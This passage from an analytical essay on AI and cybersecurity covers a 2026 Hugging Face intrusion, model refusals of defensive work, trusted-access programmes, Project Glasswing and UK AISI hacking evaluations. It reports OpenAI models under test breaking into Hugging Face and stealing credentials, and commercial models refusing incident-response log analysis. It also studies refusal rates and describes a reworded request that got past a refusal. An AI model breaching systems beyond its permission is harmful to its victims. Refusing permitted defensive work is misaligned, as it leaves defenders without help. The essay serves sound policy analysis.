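A group attacking one ministry or one exchange doesn't need 10,000 agents. RAND assumes an OC4 operation involves 100 people, and one server could run more agents than that, though an agent isn't necessarily as useful as a skilled person. A thief would need tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers only if it wanted to attack a great many victims at once or sell the model as a service. North Korea could pay for those servers with the proceeds of the Binance theft.

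Stolen weights also lose their value fairly quickly as open-weight models catch up. Within a year, a thief might have little that others couldn't download for free. An intelligence agency that can break in again whenever a better model appears would therefore gain much more from stealing weights than a gang that succeeds once by luck.

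## The Hugging Face intrusion, where guardrails blocked the defenders

Open-weight models are useful to defenders as well as thieves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to an open-weight model when guardrails on commercial models blocked its requests for help with an intruder.

### Seventeen thousand actions to explain

The intruder got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes data. Over a weekend it collected login credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards.

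Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts the company's security alerts to separate real threats from daily noise. Several alerts taken together revealed the intruder. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system rated the alerts as less serious than they were, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

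The company then had to turn a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys, into a timeline and a list of every credential the intruder had touched. It first gave this work to commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they "refused a large part of that work". The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

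Fable's stricter guardrail, then about two weeks old, may have made refusals more likely, although Anthropic designed it to stop a different trick.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. AI agents using the model finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems, which would have been an advantage even if Claude had answered every question.

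### What the refusals cost

Refusals hindered Hugging Face more than any lack of model capability did. GLM-5.2 wasn't the strongest model available. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6. But GLM-5.2 would read the evidence, which made it more useful than a slightly stronger model that refused.

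Hugging Face didn't report how much time it lost before it switched. It probably lost less than most companies would have, because it has its own AI chips and staff who work with open models every day. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether smaller organizations could do the same without an expensive server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Even if that's right, a hospital under attack is unlikely to have four of them set up.

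The intruder got in through weaknesses in data processing, not because of the guardrails, and the underrated alerts gave it time to spread. It had already taken the credentials by the time Claude refused to help. The refusals instead put the cleanup at risk, because a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder has can't be sure it has locked the intruder out.

The Hugging Face intrusion did not involve a middle-tier adversary. The intruder wasn't trying to lock files or demand a ransom, and a ransomware group with the same access could have done much more damage while the responders looked for a model whose guardrails wouldn't block them. We also can't infer from a single incident how often guardrails block defenders.

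### How often models refuse defensive work

The best measurement is still Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders, in which models refused 12.2% of requests overall. The models refused 18.9% of requests about incident response but none that the researchers classed as log analysis, which seems hard to reconcile with what happened at Hugging Face.

The way the researchers sorted the requests probably explains this. A program checked eight categories in order and put each request in the first one whose keywords it contained. Log analysis came last, so a request for help finding malware in a log counted as malware analysis. The log category was left with requests that didn't mention malware, exploits, breaches or passwords, whereas Hugging Face's log was full of such material. The result therefore doesn't show that models will read any log.

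Wording affects refusals, but refusals depend on more than individual words. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers then trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authority scored 0.57. One that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.83. So a defender can't reliably get an answer by swapping out a few words, and a responder can't reword 17,000 logged actions.

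Small changes to the wording of a refused request do sometimes work. For a competition try-out, one student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, but Llama 3.3 refused. The researchers changed "competition" to "challenge" and made a few other small edits, and the same model helped. The example also shows why guardrails exist, since the program would work just as well on someone else's network.

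The study's percentages are approximate because an automatic filter counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help". In a check of 200 responses, the filter marked 50% as refusals, while human reviewers marked only 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. But the published figures imply that the filter missed about five refusals in that check, as well as wrongly flagging about 35 responses. If it made errors at the same rates throughout the study, the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%, because the missed refusals would cancel out the false ones. The rate for malware analysis would fall from 34% to about 26%.

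Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but published no result. The study therefore measures how often models refused, but not whether student teams that met more refusals defended their systems worse.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures for newer models from an internal test of much riskier requests, such as those for exploit chains and ways around a login.

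| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic trusted access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, a newer specialist model | 95.0% |

Basic trusted access makes almost no difference here because it removes only the filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol itself has also learned to refuse such requests, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that.

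These figures don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 98% of defensive work. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a complete tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. Some professional testers need such a tool, but attackers could also use it to take over other people's accounts. For more ordinary work, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no numbers.

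Researchers disagree about how models should decide which cybersecurity requests to refuse. Campbell and colleagues want models to assess a user's intent and recognize genuine authorization. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes judging the technical content of a request and ignoring what users say about themselves. A model would weigh an answer's contribution to an attack, potential harm and technical complexity against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

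Hugging Face's requests might have been answered under that approach. The intruder already knew its own commands, and explaining them would have helped the victim a great deal. Judging requests by their content also gives liars no advantage. But it can't settle cases like the cookie tool, where the honest tester and the thief need exactly the same code, so an AI company has to know who is asking.

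### What trusted access unlocks

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for most defenders, which covers malware analysis and incident response, and a Red tier for people who develop exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Anyone can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, find flaws in their own software and sort security alerts, but filters may interrupt malware analysis, so the program is meant for work like Hugging Face's.

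| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| Open only to organizations | Red | Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
| Target for a decision | None given | Seven business days |
| Strongest general models | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 only with Red | Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 |
| Work on customers' systems | Only through a separate partner program | Separate approval for each service |

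Anthropic blocks requests for ransomware code and mass data theft even from approved users, according to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's program.

OpenAI's Blue tier also falls behind as new models come out. A defender with only Blue can use either an older model that refuses less often or GPT-6.2 with standard safeguards. Even approved users have to switch Daybreak on, which a responder in a hurry could easily forget.

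Hugging Face could have applied to OpenAI's trusted access program before the intrusion, but OpenAI brought it in only afterward. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes the program as of June 2026, already listed malware analysis among the permitted uses. If a company at the center of the AI industry wasn't enrolled, many hospitals and ministries probably aren't either.

### Late approval and lost access

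A defender that waits until an attack to apply may get its answer too late. In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. A company that found an intruder on a Saturday and applied at once might have waited until Tuesday. Hugging Face, by comparison, finished its analysis in hours. By October Anthropic had lengthened the target to seven business days, so the same company could wait ten days.

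Some people get through verification much faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its writer was approved about three hours after Claude blocked a request, and that the writer agreed with the block. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a similar case from September, when a filter stopped Opus 5.5 in the middle of a session with Sebastian van de Meer, who has run a German technology blog since 2003. He went through verification the same day. Both writers had public work that Anthropic could check, and AppSec Santa's writer suspected that this was what Anthropic looked for. A hospital's only IT administrator may have nothing similar to show.

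Van de Meer also points out that Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Something the intruder left behind can therefore trigger a block even when the responder's question is harmless.

In August 2026 some individual researchers lost access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized for what it called its own error, but didn't make clear whether the error was approving these people or removing them. Those who received an email could reapply, but OpenAI didn't promise to restore their access. People who fail verification can't retry or appeal, and support staff can't overrule the result.

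*OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that individual members also had to set up a physical security key by September 1 or return to the standard model. This requirement is easier to justify because criminals have already run attacks through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and a stolen Daybreak account would give them a model with fewer refusals.

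Hiring an incident response firm may not solve the problem. Anthropic requires a firm to get approval for each service it offers, even if the firm already has access for its own systems, and the firm's customers can receive only finished work, such as a report or patched code. OpenAI lets approved partners use its models on customers' behalf. A ministry would do well to ask a firm what its access permits before signing a contract.

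The defenders who face some of the worst threats may also find it hardest to qualify for access. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to share. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve police, military or intelligence customers. These precautions are sensible given what NSO's customers and Project Raven did. But a hospital in a country with corrupt police needs protection too, and it has little control over the conditions that may count against it.

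### Why the companies keep their guardrails

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies guardrails by explaining that the ability to find and fix a flaw also helps people exploit it. Anthropic says its public models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that it is trying to reduce mistaken blocks when people write secure code. OpenAI gives the same reason for guardrails and admits that its filters can stop legitimate defense. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues that defenders have a brief advantage before the strongest hacking abilities become widely available, and OpenAI wants them to use it to fix weaknesses.

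OpenAI also warns that a model with reduced safeguards may cause harm through its own behavior, even if nobody tries to misuse it. The intrusion at Hugging Face is an example.

There is some evidence that guardrails help. The hackers Anthropic described in September used weaker models than Fable and Mythos, though they would presumably have preferred the stronger ones if they could have used them freely.

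Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run on their own machines before they need it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further, telling Fortune that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Delangue's business depends on open models, but what happened to his company supports his point.

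David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew the broader conclusion that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing. His argument is persuasive for the work Hugging Face was doing. If anyone can download a model that will analyze an exploit, Claude's refusal doesn't keep that help from attackers and mostly hinders people who use commercial products. But the argument doesn't justify removing guardrails on abilities that open models still lack, because refusals can keep those abilities from attackers for at least a few months.

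Following Hugging Face's advice is easier than changing the guardrails, because a defender can do it without anyone's approval. But a ministry that doesn't allow Chinese software would have to find an alternative to GLM-5.2 and test it on real malware before an intrusion.

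## Project Glasswing and giving defenders the stronger model first

Hugging Face got help from a suitable AI model only after the intruder had taken its credentials. With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to help defenders earlier by letting them find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model that could find the same ones.

### What Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release it publicly. It gave access to organizations whose software many others depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations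 got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

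The model could also build attacks from the flaws it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this worried Anthropic most. For example, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. NSO's researchers do much the same work on phones.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. In October it moved the members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which offers newer models as well as Mythos Preview.

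### What the model did in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and on a simulated company network. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The network test, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

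AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts a month later, and also solved a second simulation that the original had failed.

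The simulated company had no security team, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company once someone had given it access to the network. Many ransomware victims are that poorly defended, but a finance ministry with people watching its logs is not.

Later models have done well on a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack path. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

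### Why most of the reported flaws remain open

In a follow-up to its April announcement, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

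Fixing these flaws has been much slower than finding them. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026), which counts flaws found by all of Anthropic's models.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
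| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws between those dates, or about 23 a week. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years to patch. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't count every patch and some of the 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without an outside review may be wrong.

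Outsiders had reason to be skeptical of the early numbers. In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's public list included only 27 fixed flaws and left out the one flaw Anthropic had identified by catalog number in April. That flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, is now on the list with many others. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them.

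Too few people are available to fix the reported flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. So a defender without access to the strongest model can still do a lot of useful work if it has staff to check and install the fixes.

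The backlog also gives an attacker a reason to wait. A group that gets a model as good as Mythos Preview can search the same public code and may find many of the same flaws. It needs only one flaw that works against its target, and it doesn't have to write a careful report or wait for a volunteer to reply.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement, since AISI dates the jump in ability of both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April 2026. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. It scored 71.4% on a set of expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

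But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can monitor its users and block them. Anthropic can do the same with Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model it released to the public, which came out with filters on June 9. An open-weight model matters more to a ransomware group that wants no limits.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to have been the first open-weight model to finish "The Last Ones". Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, 16 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and TechInformed confirms that it has since published them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model before then. It finished in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

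Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. It completed 17 steps on average, only one more than Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The agencies also tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 turned none of them into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so with about 20.

The general lag between open-weight and closed models helps to estimate when an open-weight model would catch up fully. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

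| Event | Time since April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reaches a similar level | Up to 23 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with filters | 9 weeks |
| Planned release of Kimi K3's weights | 16 weeks |
| An open-weight model fully matches Mythos Preview, if the measured lag holds | 4 to 7 months, so August to November |

The last row is a projection. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Still, by December 2026 a full match has probably arrived or is close. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

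Defenders lost about two weeks of their head start when a US government order in June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent that time working with Anthropic.

Defenders with trusted access also get a new head start each time a stronger closed model comes out. A company in Anthropic's program can now use Mythos 5.1, so it should still be months ahead of an attacker that relies on open weights. But each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, and somebody has to fix those too.

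A patient group can wait fairly cheaply. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on two of the $500,000 servers assumed earlier for stolen weights, but buying them would use up the whole budget RAND assumes for an OC3 group. Renting the same number of chips at the earlier price would cost about $46,000 a month. If each attempt on a network like AISI's has a one in ten chance of succeeding, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

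### Whether that was long enough to patch

Researchers who find a flaw usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The 45 days give people time to install the patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. A flaw reported on April 7 could therefore have had a patch by April 21, and users would have had until early June to install it before the details became public, well before Kimi K3's weights came out.

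That is close to the best case. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22, and the two-week average presumably excludes unpatched flaws. More than two-thirds of the open-source reports on the November dashboard came after May 22. A flaw reported in late July would reach its 90-day limit in late October, when an open-weight model might already match Mythos Preview.

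The 45 days are also a convention, and many people take far longer to install a patch. Criminals were still using the Coruna kit against iPhones nearly two years after Apple had fixed the last of the browser flaws it exploited. A head start of four to seven months is long enough for a careful organization to install most of its patches, but Coruna's victims would have needed much more time.

Waiting for a better open-weight model suits ransomware groups, which can attack whoever is slowest to patch. A spyware vendor has more to lose by waiting, because Apple and Google are using the strongest models to look for the flaws it depends on. If either company breaks its only working exploit chain, the vendor can't wait for a better model.

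### How the restriction leaked

Data-labeling contractors outside the program used Mythos Preview for about two weeks in spring 2026 with an improperly obtained key. According to Anthropic, the model was running without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners carefully, but between May 2025 and April 2026 roughly 50,000 people had access to the systems where the leak occurred. Outside suppliers vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers during that time. North Korea already has thousands of workers who apply for remote jobs under false names.

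Anthropic found that nobody had taken customer data, but revoking access to a model doesn't recover what someone has already learned from it. Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their first month. They searched their own code, which outsiders often can't see, but anyone can read open-source code. A skilled group with two weeks of access could have compiled a list of flaws and exploited each one until it was fixed.

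So a middle-tier attacker with an insider at a supplier might not have to wait for open weights, though there is no sign that these contractors worked for such a group.

### The case for a defenders' window

OpenAI makes a similar argument for giving defenders a head start. Its *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread and sophisticated. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes the intrusion at Hugging Face as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do within months. OpenAI's own models carried out that intrusion, so the company has direct experience of the danger. It also has a commercial interest in selling defensive tools.

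The window is meant to give defenders time to fix the many old flaws in existing software. When a developer fixes one, attackers can't use it against anyone who installs the patch, however good their AI becomes later. If defenders fix enough of these flaws first, attackers with better models will find fewer. Mozilla's work on Firefox suggests that this is possible for a well-staffed company that controls its own code.

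Nobody knows how many flaws open-source software contains. Anthropic's count of possible flaws grew from about 23,000 in May to about 38,000 in November. Part of the increase comes from searching more code with newer models, but there is little sign that the flaws are running out. Developers also keep writing new code, although they can use the same models to check it before release.

The window matters less for attackers who don't depend on new flaws. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, acknowledged in April that malicious groups "don’t need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). The hackers who robbed Binance used a fake job interview, so a group like that doesn't need to wait for a better model, and fixing every flaw in Linux wouldn't have stopped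 them.

### Organizations outside the program

After the June expansion, only about 200 organizations had joined Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the program had reached about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic picked partners whose software many others use. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small clinic without access to Mythos therefore still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. This is a sensible use of limited access, and it probably protects more people than giving the model to 200 clinics would have.

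But Microsoft can't fix the clinic's weak passwords, the database it left open to the internet, or the booking system a local company wrote for it ten years ago. A ransomware group can choose its victims, so it will look for organizations like the clinic as better-known software gets harder to attack.

OpenAI argued for wider access from the start. Its April plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposed letting many kinds of vetted defenders use stronger models under tighter controls. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its Daybreak program over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. If 100,000 organizations shared this equally, each would get $10,000 in access. That could pay for a lot of scanning, but a town with one IT administrator would still need someone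 to act on the results.

Wider access also increases the risk of a leak. Each new member has employees whom a cartel could threaten and computers that North Korea could break into. Anthropic requires members to meet its security standards, but small organizations are less likely to be able to meet them. Giving the model to the organizations that most need help may therefore carry the most risk.

### Patches that reveal flaws

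A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the change, work out what the developer fixed, and attack people who haven't installed the new version. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A user who takes the usual 45 days to install a patch would be exposed for almost all of that time.

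In July, open-weight models still seemed unable to do this against difficult targets. Kimi K3's failure to take control through any of the 41 Chrome flaws is good evidence, because it was given the flaws and only had to write the exploits. A gang without expert staff would have had to wait for a better model. NSO's researchers could have used Kimi K3 for the easier stages and done the rest themselves, so publishing patches probably helped the most skilled groups first.

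Installing patches faster is a better remedy than holding them back. Without the patches, careful organizations would be exposed along with careless ones, and attackers could still find the flaws on their own. Anthropic advises companies to spend less time testing patches, but a poorly tested patch can break a hospital's systems.

The number of patches is making this harder. After Palo Alto Networks began using Mythos Preview, it put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. So many critical flaws became public in October 2026, including in the software-development platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working.

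That may be right for organizations that can keep up. But a hospital that used to install its patches on time could now fall behind, even if it is as careful as before. A ransomware group could then get in through a flaw the hospital hadn't patched yet, without having to find a new one.

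## What decides whether a restricted defender holds

A hospital that falls behind on its software patches needs people to install them, and an AI with fewer restrictions wouldn't provide them. In other cases, the limits on a defender's AI could decide the outcome. Several researchers have argued about when a well-behaved defender can beat an attacker with no such limits, though most of them were considering a larger problem, AI systems that nobody controls.

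### Copying whatever the attacker does

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known reason for optimism. He supposes that for any strategy a badly motivated AI could use to gain influence, people with well-behaved AI could use a similar one and gain about as much influence with the same resources. If they start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

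The name comes from game theory. In games like Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could open with any move and then use that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible. So the first player can always do at least as well as the second, though the proof doesn't show how. Christiano similarly assumes that defenders have some strategy as good as their attackers'. He doesn't mean that they should imitate attackers move by move, which would leave them always a move behind.

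Restrictions break the assumption because attackers and defenders can no longer do the same things with AI. The defender's AI refuses even to explain an exploit that the attacker's AI would write, and a defender outside a trusted access program has to use a weaker model. A model that its developer never releases doesn't give either side an advantage unless someone steals it.

Greater resources can make up for some of these handicaps. If guardrails make a security team's AI 80% as productive, the team can compensate by buying 25% more of it. But if the model refuses all malware analysis, buying more of it won't help. The team then has to spend its money on something else, such as human analysts or a server for an open-weight model like the one Hugging Face used.

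Christiano also had in mind a contest in which both sides seek resources they could use for almost any purpose. A cryptocurrency exchange isn't in that contest with North Korea. It can't steal the money back, so it has to prevent the theft. One reader of Christiano's post objected that a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources could win if attacking is much easier than defending. The same advantage, on a smaller scale, lets a gang of 27 people extort companies far richer than itself. Sometimes, though, defending is easier. Apple can break an NSO exploit chain by fixing one of the flaws it relies on, without having to copy NSO's work.

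Another reader argued that obedience conflicts with competitiveness, because an AI that follows its user's mistaken instructions will do worse than one that ignores them. A security team puts its AI at a similar disadvantage when it makes the AI wait for a person's approval. The AI in the Jadepuffer attack fixed its login problem in 31 seconds, and few managers could read and approve a request that quickly.

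### Defenders who stay within the law

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that law-abiding defenders are enough. "AGI" here means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In an earlier post, which Max Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes writes that an out-of-control AGI, unlike a good one, could steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars or blackouts. It also wouldn't have to coordinate many people who want different things.

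Criminals already have several of these advantages. They use access keys stolen from victims to run attacks, and some pose as recruiters to deceive people. But they still have to coordinate. After Conti took a side in a war, someone leaked its chats. As gangs replace staff with AI, they will have fewer members who could quarrel or betray them, which brings them a little closer to what Byrnes was worried about.

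A forum post, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), describes the legal limits on different defenders. A private security company can protect its clients' machines but can do very little outside them. Police have wider powers, but only after someone breaks a law and only on their own territory. Armies and intelligence services can act abroad, at the risk of starting a larger conflict. A less restricted AI wouldn't change these limits. If the law forbids a ministry's contractor to break into an attacker's server, the break-in is still illegal even if the contractor's model would assist with it.

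In the same post, Byrnes grants that obeying the law has benefits, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. The North Korean cases suggest that these benefits matter a lot. Tether and Circle could freeze part of Binance's stolen money, and thieves have no comparable power. So I think Byrnes's objection is weaker when the attackers need to launder money afterward and stronger when the attacker is a spyware customer, who only has to read the messages.

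Besides facing guardrails and criminal law, defenders hold themselves back because they worry about reliability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard to adopt them where reliability is essential. Attackers don't have this problem. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the American think tank IAPS expects attackers to automate faster because they have stronger incentives and fewer barriers. Mistakes are more serious for defenders, since patients may suffer if a hospital's AI installs a bad patch, while a gang whose AI crashes a server loses only one of many victims.

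The forum post also includes a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain that is sufficient for total victory. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, because "sufficient" already means that winning the domain defeats the whole defense. In practice, it is hard to know how many such openings an attacker has and how likely each one is to be closed.

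### A simple model of a breach

A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how those two numbers interact. Suppose an attacker can try *k* independent routes into a ministry, and the ministry has closed each one with probability *p*. The chance that every route is closed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of a breach is 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Let *p* be 0.95 for a defender with an unrestricted AI and 0.90 for the same defender with a restricted one.

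| Routes the attacker can try | Breach, unrestricted defender | Breach, restricted defender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 50 | 92% | 99.5% | 7 points |

The restriction adds the most percentage points to an attacker's chance of success when the attacker has a moderate number of routes. A hacker with one route usually fails whether or not the defender is restricted, and a group with 50 routes usually succeeds either way. The difference is largest at about 13 routes, where the attacker has a 49% chance against an unrestricted defender and a 75% chance against a restricted one.

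The effect of the restriction looks different when measured in routes. A breach becomes more likely than not at 14 routes for the unrestricted defender and at seven for the restricted one. Because the restricted defender leaves twice as many routes open, in this model it reaches any given level of risk at about half the number of routes. This holds even at the ends of the table, where the restriction barely changes the percentages.

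The attacker's AI also matters, because it makes routes cheaper to try. Going from 10 routes to 50 raises the unrestricted defender's risk by 52 points, about twice the largest increase caused by the restriction. A defender whose restrictions were all lifted could therefore still be worse off than before if attackers could make five times as many attempts for the same money.

### Routes that are neither independent nor equal

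Real routes aren't independent, and some are far weaker than others. Here is the same calculation with ten routes and one assumption changed at a time.

| Version of the model | Loss, unrestricted | Loss, restricted | Routes at which loss becomes likelier than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 65% | 14 and 7 |
| Half of defenders are careful, half careless | 35% | 52% | 19 and 10 |
| One route is open half the time | 68% | 81% | 2 and 2 |
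| The restriction affects only half of the routes | 40% | 54% | 14 and 9 |
| The defender catches half of all break-ins in time | 22% | 40% | 28 and 14 |

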